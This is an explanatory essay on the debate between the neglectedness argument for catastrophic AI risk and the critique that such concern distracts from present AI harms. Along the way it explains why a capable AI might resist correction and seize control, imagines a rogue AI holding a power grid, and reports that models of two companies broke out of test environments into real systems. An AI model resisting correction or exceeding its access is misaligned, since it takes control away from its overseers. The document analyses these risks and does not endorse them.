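# The neglectedness argument for catastrophic AI risk and the distraction critique

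## What the two sides claim

People who want to reduce the harm done by artificial intelligence disagree about where to put their effort. Proponents of the neglectedness argument say it should go to the catastrophes that the most capable systems might cause, because few people work on them, while company staff, markets and regulators already deal with the harms of products in use. Proponents of the distraction critique reply that talk of future catastrophe takes attention, money and legal effort away from people whom AI systems are hurting now. Versions of the critique go back at least to 2016, and the dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when a researcher left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the technology could kill everyone.

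### The terms

Catastrophic risk, or frontier risk, is the chance of very large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, such as mass-casualty misuse, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a 2022 study that illustrates such misuse. Its researchers used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known weapons. A commentator at the political news site Talking Points Memo described a case without weapons, in which a rogue AI system takes over the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and keeps everyone else out. The commentator thought people would probably find a way to get the grid back, but that the episode would still be a catastrophe.

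Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is a system that escapes human control, and Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind it. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so it may end up with a slightly different goal. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so a capable one has a reason to resist correction. If the system has also improved itself until it can out-plan its makers, they may never regain control.

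Swoboda and colleagues would use the word "existential" only for extinction, since most of the debate is about extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also uses it for a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Ord's sense is more useful here because permanent rule by machines would be a disaster even if people survived.

Writers on both sides use these terms imprecisely. Swoboda and colleagues found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worries about extinction, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. They also found that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without noting the change. This imprecision is harmful because a reader who finds extinction far-fetched can conclude that the attack on the power grid is far-fetched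 too, although it is much easier to imagine.

Product harm is harm to users or third parties from AI products now in use, such as encouragement of self-harm, discrimination, fraud or sexual deepfakes. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *Nature*, cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

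Trust and safety teams write a company's usage rules, detect abuse and respond to harm on a live product. They make judgements like Facebook's over the Vietnam war photograph of Kim Phúc, a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Facebook removed the picture under its rule against images of nude children, then made an exception after a public backlash. Crawford and Calo used the case to illustrate what they called "deploy and comply", in which a company releases a system and repairs it when somebody complains. They thought this could bring quick improvements but was often ad hoc and reactive.

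The present harms that critics list go beyond product harms. In a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR (2023)), its founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and three co-authors responded to a call for a pause in AI training. They named worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. A trust-and-safety team might take on synthetic media, but reducing its employer's power is not part of its job. So even if companies handle product harms well, much of what the critics object to remains.

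Gebru and her co-authors also blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe are longtermists, but the neglectedness argument doesn't require longtermism, because a catastrophe within ten or twenty years would kill people who are alive today.

### Two claims that do not compete

According to the neglectedness argument, an additional researcher, dollar or hour of a legislator's time does more good against catastrophic risk than against product harm. The reason given is that so few resources go to catastrophic risk that useful and fairly easy work remains undone, whereas customers, lawyers and regulators already press companies to fix their products. The comparison also depends on the size of each problem and the chance of making progress on it. A person can accept all this and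 still think that biased court software is a disgrace. The argument weakens as more people take up the work, so it could have been right in 2016 and wrong ten years later.

The distraction critique claims that rising concern about catastrophe causes effort against present harms to fall, or to grow less than it otherwise would have. The second possibility makes the claim hard to test, because nobody can observe how much effort there would otherwise have been. Interest in AI of every kind has grown since 2016, so concern about catastrophe may have held back concern about discrimination even if both rose. Coverage of discrimination might also fall for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

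Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction critique into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they press for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future developments. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of AI today. Together, the premises imply that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms, but each needs its own support. For instance, more investment in AI need not mean less work on discriminatory software. Swoboda and colleagues note that the extra money could pay for work on both future and present problems.

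The word "distraction" also carries a judgement. A critic who uses it is usually claiming both that concern about catastrophe displaces other work and that the other work mattered more. Evidence about budgets, headlines and laws can test the first claim, but the second depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

Neither claim implies the other or rules it out. The table gives one possible state of affairs for each combination.

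| | Concern about catastrophe reduces effort on present harms | Concern about catastrophe does not reduce effort on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| An extra unit of effort does most good on catastrophic risk | Both claims are true. Work on catastrophe is short of people and recruits them from teams that study discrimination or fraud. | Only the neglectedness argument is right. Work on catastrophe is short of people and grows on money and staff that would never have gone to present harms. |
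| An extra unit of effort does more good on present harms | Only the distraction critique is right. Frightening headlines push a sound bill on product harms off the agenda and little safety comes of them. | Both claims are false. Work on catastrophe is crowded or futile, but work on present harms carries on as before. |

Both can be true, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 200 people work on product harms and 10 on catastrophic risk, and that one more person on catastrophic risk would achieve twice as much as one of the 200 does now. If a newcomer takes a job on catastrophic risk, work on product harms loses nothing. If one of the 200 takes it, the critic is right that product harms have lost a worker, and the defender of the neglectedness argument is right that the move did more good than harm. Proof of displacement would therefore not by itself refute the neglectedness argument.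 But if a hundred people made the same move, useful jobs on product harms would go unfilled and the easy work on catastrophic risk would run out, which would undermine the premise that catastrophic risk is the neglected problem.

### What can be lost to distraction

Critics who speak of distraction fear different losses, and some mean the loss of public attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that the resignation post of September 2026 had more than 150 million views within days. The question is whether people read, searched and talked less about product harms as a result. Counts of news stories and searches can help to answer it if the analysis accounts for events such as a major model release, which can raise interest in every AI topic at once. Total attention can also grow, since a reader who comes to read about extinction may stay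 for an article about deepfakes.

Other critics say that concern about catastrophic risk takes money and staff from work on present harms. Crawford and Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying the effects of systems already in use. Grant and hiring records are the relevant evidence, but totals are not enough because they don't show where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation that closes a programme on algorithmic discrimination to open one on AI takeover has taken money from work on present harms, whereas a donor who funds AI takeover research but would never have paid for the discrimination programme has not.

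The remaining loss is in rule-making. Two days after the post, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Such a bill shows displacement only if it causes a rule on product harms to stall, shrink or lose its hearing. Lawmakers can also take up both subjects, or put them in the same bill. Gebru also worries about who gets to decide. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected in a CNN interview to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. The article takes her point to be that this framing can remove decisions about AI from public debate.

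Each of these losses can happen without the others. Extinction risk can dominate the news for a week without changing any grants, and a funder can change its priorities without press coverage. Evidence about headlines is therefore weak evidence about budgets or laws.

### How the quarrel arose

Crawford and Calo published their article in October 2016, the week the White House released a report on the future of AI. They argued that the field had a "blind spot" because hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems, yet researchers had no agreed way to assess the lasting effects on the people subject to them. Public debate, they said, focused mainly on hypothetical situations, above all a takeover by intelligent machines.

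The dispute reached a much larger public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. Three days after its publication, Gebru and her co-authors replied through DAIR that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that it addressed none of the harms already under way.

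A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). Ethicists replied quickly. At a human-rights conference that June, Gebru called the story of AI as an existential threat a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies.

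The latest round of the debate began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also reported that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and feared a later superintelligence. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

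Critics responded by repeating the charge of 2016 and 2023 in stronger words. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings a form of hype that serves the industry, though he did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Sincere warnings can still distract people. There is some evidence that Coxon was sincere: Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

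The two camps do not correspond to the AI industry and its opponents. Nick Clegg, when he was in charge of global affairs at Meta, argued like the critics that current problems deserved full attention, and Coxon accused his own former employers of acting irresponsibly. Some people who warn of catastrophe also don't make the neglectedness argument. The extinction statement ranked AI beside pandemics and nuclear war but did not compare it with product harms. The pause letter comes closer, with its complaint that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it required, but it does not address whether additional money should go to preventing catastrophe or discrimination. Critics who call catastrophic risk a distraction are therefore often responding to people who have made claims about danger but not about priorities.

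Some observers take neither side. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, thought that Coxon exaggerated what the technology was likely to do soon, but found his account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting. The commentator at Talking Points Memo, who quoted Marcus with approval, thought that critics, most of them left-leaning, had been too quick to dismiss Coxon. The commentator's own objection was that the fixation on extinction made every lesser disaster look trivial.

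## The case for working on catastrophic risk because few others do

The neglectedness argument depends on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, how much more an extra person can achieve where few others work, and what reasons companies have to fix their own products. Someone can agree with it on one of these points and disagree on the others.

### How much a catastrophe would cost

Longtermists give the highest estimates of what is at stake. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. They note that recorded history goes back only about 5,000 years. Humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

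Greaves and MacAskill's argument has two premises, which Elliott Thornley sets out in *Summary*, his short guide to their paper. The first is that the expected number of future people is vast. Even a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, gives an expected 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least a trillion trillion, because people might also settle space or create digital minds. The second premise is that people alive today can predictably improve this future, for instance by making extinction less likely, since extinction is permanent.

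They then compare a dollar spent on the far future with a dollar spent on people now. They estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would cut the risk of extinction over the next century by about one in 2.2 million. If there are a trillion trillion future lives, this comes to about 200 million extra lives for every $100, whereas the best ways of helping people now save about 0.025 lives per $100. If there are only 100 trillion, the same spending would save roughly 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the best present-day charities. Readers who give no weight to people in space or minds in computers will therefore find this example much less impressive.

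Greaves and MacAskill also apply the argument to AI in a way that doesn't depend on extinction. Some people think it is no loss if future people never exist, but most of them would still want any people who do exist to have good lives. A superintelligent system could shape those lives for a very long time, so influencing its development matters on this view too. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also appeals to the good future that a catastrophe would prevent.

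Critics call it fanatical to pursue tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Thornley gives the example of choosing between spending $1 billion on AI for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and using the money to help many people almost for certain. Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing all such bets also has implausible consequences, and that the real probabilities may not be so small.

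Proponents can avoid this dispute by counting only people who are alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, because many voters reject its premise and it would justify imposing extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to many other decisions.

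Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. AI accounts for more than half of that risk. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. Shulman and Thornley say that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

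The AI part of the calculation is the weakest. Ord estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe, then multiplied the two to get 10%. Both estimates are judgements. His definition of "existential" also includes disasters that might leave most people alive, so his 10% is not a 10% chance of five billion deaths. Shulman and Thornley accept that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones. They also say that their conclusion often requires only that the risk be above some low value. This is reasonable, because even a tenth of their figure would mean hundreds of thousands of expected American deaths in ten years.

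But this does not settle whether catastrophic risk should take priority over product harms. Money spent on finding discriminatory software may also pass a cost-benefit test. To show that the next dollar should go to catastrophic risk, proponents need a way to compare the two kinds of spending.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual method comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a detailed version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which it developed from a method created by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

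The method has three parts. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources going to it. Neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already gets. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the method, writes the three parts as ratios:

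Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra dollar or extra person.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the formula is empty because terms in it cancel. Any quantity, even the number of dragons in a fantasy novel, could go on the top of one ratio and the bottom of the next without changing the answer. This is right about the formula alone. Neglectedness becomes informative only with the further empirical claim that a 1% increase in resources solves about the same share of a problem whether it gets a million dollars or a billion.

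Returns of this kind are logarithmic. If R is the money already going to a problem, the share solved is k × ln(R) plus a constant, where k measures tractability. One more dollar then solves an additional share of k ÷ R. If S is the scale of the problem, the good done by that dollar is:

S × k ÷ R

The good done by an extra dollar is scale times tractability divided by the resources already spent. A 1% funding increase costs $1 million for a problem that gets $100 million a year and $20 million for one that gets $2 billion. If both increases solve the same share of their problems, a dollar solves twenty times as much of the less-funded problem.

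Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns are roughly logarithmic in fields made up of many different problems. People tend to take the easy opportunities first, so each new advance takes more resources than the last. Nicholas Rescher found in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rose by a steady amount each year while resources grew exponentially, as this pattern predicts. New drug approvals in the United States also stayed roughly steady while spending grew exponentially, although Cotton-Barratt notes that running out of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason.

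He also thinks the pattern fails at the very start and the very end of a field. He cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but returns proportional to the square root of resources in new ones. Research on AI catastrophe is young, so the square-root rule may apply to it. A tenfold rise in funding would then cut the value of an extra dollar by a factor of about three, instead of ten under the logarithmic rule. The early advantage of a neglected field would last longer than the formula suggests.

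### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that problem A is a harm that AI products are causing now. Solving it would be worth 100 units of good, and people spend $2 billion a year on it. Problem B is a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening. Preventing it would be worth 1,000 units if it were otherwise going to happen, so solving B is worth 50 units on average. People spend $100 million a year on B. Suppose also that the problems are equally tractable, meaning that a 1% rise in spending on either one solves 0.1% of it.

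An extra $1 million raises spending on A by 0.05%, which solves 0.005% of the problem and does 0.005 units of good. The same amount raises spending on B by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does 0.05 units of good. The money therefore does ten times as much good on B, although solving A would be worth twice as much on average.

| Invented case | Average value of solving it | Yearly spending | Good done by an extra $1 million |
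|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 | $2 billion | 0.005 |
| Problem B, 5% probability | 50 | $100 million | 0.05 |
| Problem B, 0.5% probability | 5 | $100 million | 0.005 |
| Problem B, 5% probability, more funding | 50 | $1 billion | 0.005 |

The advantage disappears if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.5%, or if spending to prevent it reaches $1 billion. Thoughtful people disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by much more than a factor of ten, and funding for a small field can grow tenfold in a few years. A proponent therefore has to defend current figures for both probability and spending.

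In this example, a donor with new money should give it to catastrophic risk (B) until its funding reaches $1 billion, at which point a dollar does equal good on either problem. After that, the donor should divide the money two to one in favour of product harms (A), because solving A is worth twice as much on average. So a person can accept the neglectedness argument and still think that product harms should get more money in total. Moving $1 million of existing money from A to B would also do good overall, as moving a worker did in the earlier example, because it would lose 0.005 units on A and gain 0.05 on B.

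Equal tractability is a generous assumption. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on a greaterwrong.com mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most problems should be within a factor of ten of a typical problem's tractability, in either direction. It assumes that doubling the resources for a typical problem would solve 10% of it. Solving 10% of a problem ten times less tractable would take about a thousand times the resources, and few solvable problems are that hard. Doubling the resources would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one.

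Spending can differ by much more than the factor of twenty in the example. 80,000 Hours notes that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. Neglectedness will usually decide the comparison when budgets differ by a factor of thousands, but tractability can easily reverse it when they differ by a factor of twenty. If progress on B were ten times harder than on A, B's advantage would be gone.

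Which problem someone should work on also depends on how good they would be at the work. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. An expert at finding bias in hiring software might therefore do more good by staying in her field than by becoming a mediocre researcher on AI takeover, even if the average newcomer should choose takeover research.

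### Why companies might fix product harms and leave catastrophes alone

The budgets in the example are invented, but proponents also have a theoretical reason to expect a gap between real ones. If a chatbot gives a paying customer dangerous medical advice, the customer may cancel, tell a journalist, sue the company or complain to a regulator that can fine it. Each of these costs the company money, so it has a commercial reason to pay a trust-and-safety team to prevent such cases, even if nobody there cares about the customer.

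Most of the cost of a catastrophe is external, falling on people other than the company and its customers. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many people it harms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion is about to release a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. A profit-seeking company would therefore pay up to $500 million to remove the risk, while the world as a whole should be willing to pay 200 times as much. If humanity went extinct, there would also be no customers, courts or regulators left to punish the company.

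Qureshi (2026), in the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, argues that AI companies want to make money, face pressure to move quickly, and do not fully account for the risks they impose on society. She thinks governments do not reliably correct for this, because politicians worry about public opinion and the next election.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that delays a release for safety reasons bears the whole cost of the delay, while its rivals and everyone else share the benefit. Shulman and Thornley add that the companies most likely to release a dangerous system are those that most underestimate the danger. If nine companies judge a system too risky and a tenth is more optimistic, the tenth releases it and exposes everyone to the risk.

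Companies do have some commercial reasons to prevent catastrophes, because smaller accidents can happen first and customers can see them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models, which put both companies at risk of losing business and attracting regulation. Measures that prevent such break-ins may also prevent worse ones. But a company has a commercial reason to do only what protects it from the smaller accidents, and that may not be enough to control a much more capable system.

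The same reasoning also predicts that companies will neglect many product harms. Courts were the customers for the software that ProPublica investigated, so a defendant who received an unfair score could not switch to another supplier, and a satisfied court had no reason to stop paying for it. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may never have used the program that made it. These harms are external costs, just as the harms of a catastrophe would be, even though they come from ordinary products already in use.

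Other harms are hard to trace. An applicant rejected by a hiring program may learn only that she did not get the job. Even if she suspects discrimination, she would have to compare many applicants' results to detect it. She is therefore unlikely to sue, and the company is unlikely to lose customers. Harms that are small for each victim are also easy to neglect, since nobody will hire a lawyer to recover a few dollars, even if a million people lost the same amount.

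Companies can also profit from harm to their own customers. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day may be becoming dangerously dependent on it, and he may also be one of the company's most loyal subscribers. Persuading him to log off could cost the company revenue, so it has a commercial reason to leave the harm alone, and only a lawsuit, a regulator or a scandal is likely to make it act.

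A lawsuit or fine can make a company pay for harm it causes, but only if someone notices the harm, shows what caused it and has a law to rely on. There is therefore good theoretical reason to expect companies to prevent obvious injuries to paying customers, but much less reason to expect them to prevent discrimination, deepfakes or dependence, which are among the harms critics raise most often. Evidence is needed to judge how well companies, courts and regulators handle these harms in practice.

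One difference between product harms and catastrophes still favours the proponents. People can learn from product harms after they happen. Even under the "deploy and comply" approach that Crawford and Calo disliked, victims of a bad product can complain, and legislators can change the law for the next case. Nobody can repair a system after it has killed everyone or permanently taken control. Even if the market neglects both kinds of harm, neglecting the irreversible kind is more dangerous.

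### How good a guide neglectedness is

A problem is neglected either because people have overlooked it or because they have decided that it isn't worth the effort. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neglectedness is a weak guide when other funders have similar values, are well informed and act fairly rationally. Such funders will already have taken the best opportunities, so a problem they leave alone probably offers little.

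Longtermists say that other funders neglect catastrophic risk because they don't share longtermist values. Most people care little about the distant future, so someone who cares about it much more should expect to find good opportunities that others have left. Proponents who count only people alive today can't give this explanation, because governments and charities care about those people too. They have to argue that governments are making a mistake by their own standards, as Shulman and Thornley do, or that companies are ignoring external costs.

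A sceptic will reply that governments spend little on AI takeover because they think it very unlikely, so the low budget is not a mistake. We can't tell from the size of the budget which side is right. The neglectedness argument therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, since a low probability would both make the problem smaller and give others a good reason to neglect it.

Proponents must also decide which work to count. In an earlier 80,000 Hours guide to AI risk, Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 1,500. He left out work on AI ethics and less extreme safety problems, as well as his own time writing the guide. The range alone spans a factor of fifteen, more than the tenfold advantage in the invented example.

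Some work that Hilton left out may still help. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing. Few scientists study ageing itself, but most of the progress against it has probably come from the rest of biomedical research. Similarly, an engineer who makes a commercial model follow instructions may also be making a future model easier to control. 80,000 Hours recommends counting only direct effort, then lowering the estimate of tractability where indirect effort already accounts for much of the progress. This is sensible, but a writer who uses the small headcount without lowering the tractability estimate will exaggerate the case.

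The comparison has to use the same definition of a problem to estimate both its scale and the resources devoted to it. It would be a mistake to count every possible AI disaster toward scale but only researchers on AI takeover toward resources, because biosecurity and cybersecurity staff also work to prevent some of those disasters, such as engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids. It would also be a mistake to count every content moderator toward the resources for product harms but only a few of the harms they deal with toward scale.

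Product harms also include smaller problems that may be as neglected as any catastrophe. Suppose that $20 million of the $2 billion spent on problem A goes to finding errors in the software that courts and welfare offices use, and that solving this part is worth 10 units. Ten units divided by $20 million equals 50 units divided by $100 million, so with equal tractability an extra dollar does as much good here as on problem B. This is easy to miss in the total budget for product harms because almost all of that money goes elsewhere. A critic can therefore accept the framework and argue that software errors in courts and welfare offices are the neglected problem.

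Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, and compares this with the staff of a large conservation charity and of the World Health Organization. These comparisons may show that AI risk gets less effort than climate change or public health. But she does not compare catastrophic risk with product harms when she discusses how neglected it is, so her figures do not show whether it gets less effort than discriminatory software.

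Another difficulty is that extra resources sometimes become more useful as a field grows. *Against neglectedness* describes problems that yield little benefit until the solution is complete, and gives AI safety as a possible example. If a nearly safe superintelligence would still destroy us, half a solution might be worth nothing. The first dollar would then be no more valuable than the last, and early money would be wasted if the work were never finished.

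Cotton-Barratt's partial answer is that nobody knows in advance how much work a hard problem will take. Suppose a full solution could cost anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, and each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the cost. Raising total spending from $100 million to $1 billion then gives about a 17% chance of reaching the amount needed. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion gives another 17% but costs ten times as much. Early money therefore buys a better chance of success per dollar, even though success is all or nothing. This argument works only if the uncertainty is that wide. If experts knew the solution would cost at least $50 billion, a small increase from $100 million would achieve very little unless much more money followed.

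New fields are also harder to work in at first. In *A cause can be too neglected*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saulius writes that he once thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. He came to see it as a disadvantage too, because the first person to take up such a cause has no earlier work to build on. Hilton saw something similar in AI safety, where a shortage of experienced mentors held back newcomers. A researcher who joins after others have trained mentors and set up institutes may achieve more than one who joins before. 80,000 Hours thinks this effect is probably limited to very small fields or single organisations, and AI safety has been growing out of that stage.

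Future spending matters as well. If governments will spend heavily on preventing AI catastrophe once the danger becomes obvious, some of the work a donor pays for today would have happened anyway, and the donation only brings it forward. If, in the invented example, another $900 million reaches problem B before the danger arrives and pays for the same kind of work, an extra dollar today does no more good on B than on A.

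Popular attention to a problem may be a sign that it already has funding. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* warns readers that the problems everyone is already talking about are probably not the ones where they can do the most good. But the public can talk about a problem for years before anyone funds it, so the huge audience for Coxon's resignation post doesn't show that work on extinction risk is well funded.

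Bringing research forward by five years could be decisive if the danger is six years away, because later money might come too late, but it is worth little if the danger is fifty years away. Early researchers can also work out what the later money should pay for. A proponent who expects funding to rise can therefore still defend giving now, but needs to show that the money would pay for work that has to happen early.

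## The charge that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms

Critics who call warnings about extinction a distraction give several explanations of how such warnings could hurt people whom AI systems already harm. Some rest on the limits of human attention and others on the interests of AI companies, so refuting one does not refute the others.

### Limited attention and limited time for laws

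In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, seven weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms because attention is limited. They point out that governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics cannot study every risk at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves concern, so public attention gathers on a few subjects. The researchers compare the risk from AI with that of a large asteroid, which could wipe out humanity. Governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and the money would come out of more pressing work such as the move to clean energy.

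The obvious answer is that society can address both catastrophic risks and present harms, and many people who warn of extinction also want action on immediate harms. Richards and colleagues reply that rules written with superintelligence in mind are poorly suited to other problems. Limits on publishing AI models and their training data might help prevent a rogue system from spreading, but could also hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. A researcher who has to fill in a questionnaire about extinction may never ask whether her results are reproducible or whether her model reinforces social biases.

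They also write that putting existential risk first may weaken the effort against known harms, but that "the converse is not true". One reason is that work on present harms helps with later ones. For example, people who learn to resist AI-assisted scams would also be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Another is that there would be time to change course. Before a machine could do without humans, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

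Limited attention alone does not explain this asymmetry, because an hour that a legislator spends on scams is also an hour not spent on catastrophic risk. The asymmetry comes from the belief that warning signs of a catastrophe would appear early enough to act on, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. They note that new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, that developers understand little of how their models work, and that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. A superintelligence might also find ways to get resources or weapons without anyone's permission. Someone who shares these doubts has no reason to think that work on catastrophic risk can be postponed.

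Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite loss, so the reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice. The criticism is fair to make of anyone who argues that way, but it doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which involves no infinite loss. To answer that calculation, Richards and colleagues have to rely on their other claim, that extinction by a rogue machine is extremely unlikely.

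They want research on existential risk to continue and object only to making it a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 essay for Undark, Ryan Calo, the law professor who co-wrote the 2016 article in *Nature*, agreed that people could in theory attend to both kinds of harm. But he thought that in practice money and attention are limited, and that the signatories had partly admitted this by calling extinction risk a "priority".

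In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argues for attention to present harms because AI already puts people in physical danger. Her examples are police robots, self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians, and systems that wrongly identify people as criminal suspects. None of these needs superintelligence to kill someone. She concludes that they are more dangerous than hypothetical systems "because they are real". That is too quick, because a harm can be certain without being large. A proponent of the neglectedness argument can count all these deaths in full and still ask how many more a catastrophe would cause, weighted by its probability.

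Talk of catastrophe might also lead readers to care less about present harms, even if they spend as long as ever reading about them. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that the danger of catastrophising is that "it sells too well". Next to annihilation, a biased algorithm or a leak of private data looks trivial. Researchers can test this psychological claim by showing people frightening headlines and then asking what worries them.

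### Companies and the choice of subject

Other critics think AI companies prefer a debate about extinction. *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors argued that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI, which encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. They also thought it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. The philosopher David Thorstad extended the charge to politicians, who can talk about existential risk to distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

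Calo explains why a company would rather discuss extinction than present harms. Reducing bias, surveillance or job losses takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike, and he notes that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics staff. He predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, at a tiny fraction of the cost. His account contradicts the proponents' claim that commercial pressure makes companies deal with product harms. But it depends on action against extinction costing companies little. If governments demanded costly tests of dangerous models, or a halt to training, a company would have much less reason to encourage talk of extinction.

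In the summer of 2023, executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to reduce "the most significant sources of AI risks". That August, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, called the commitments toothless. They took the quoted phrase as a hint at the apocalypse, when the companies could have named wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography or wage theft by management software.

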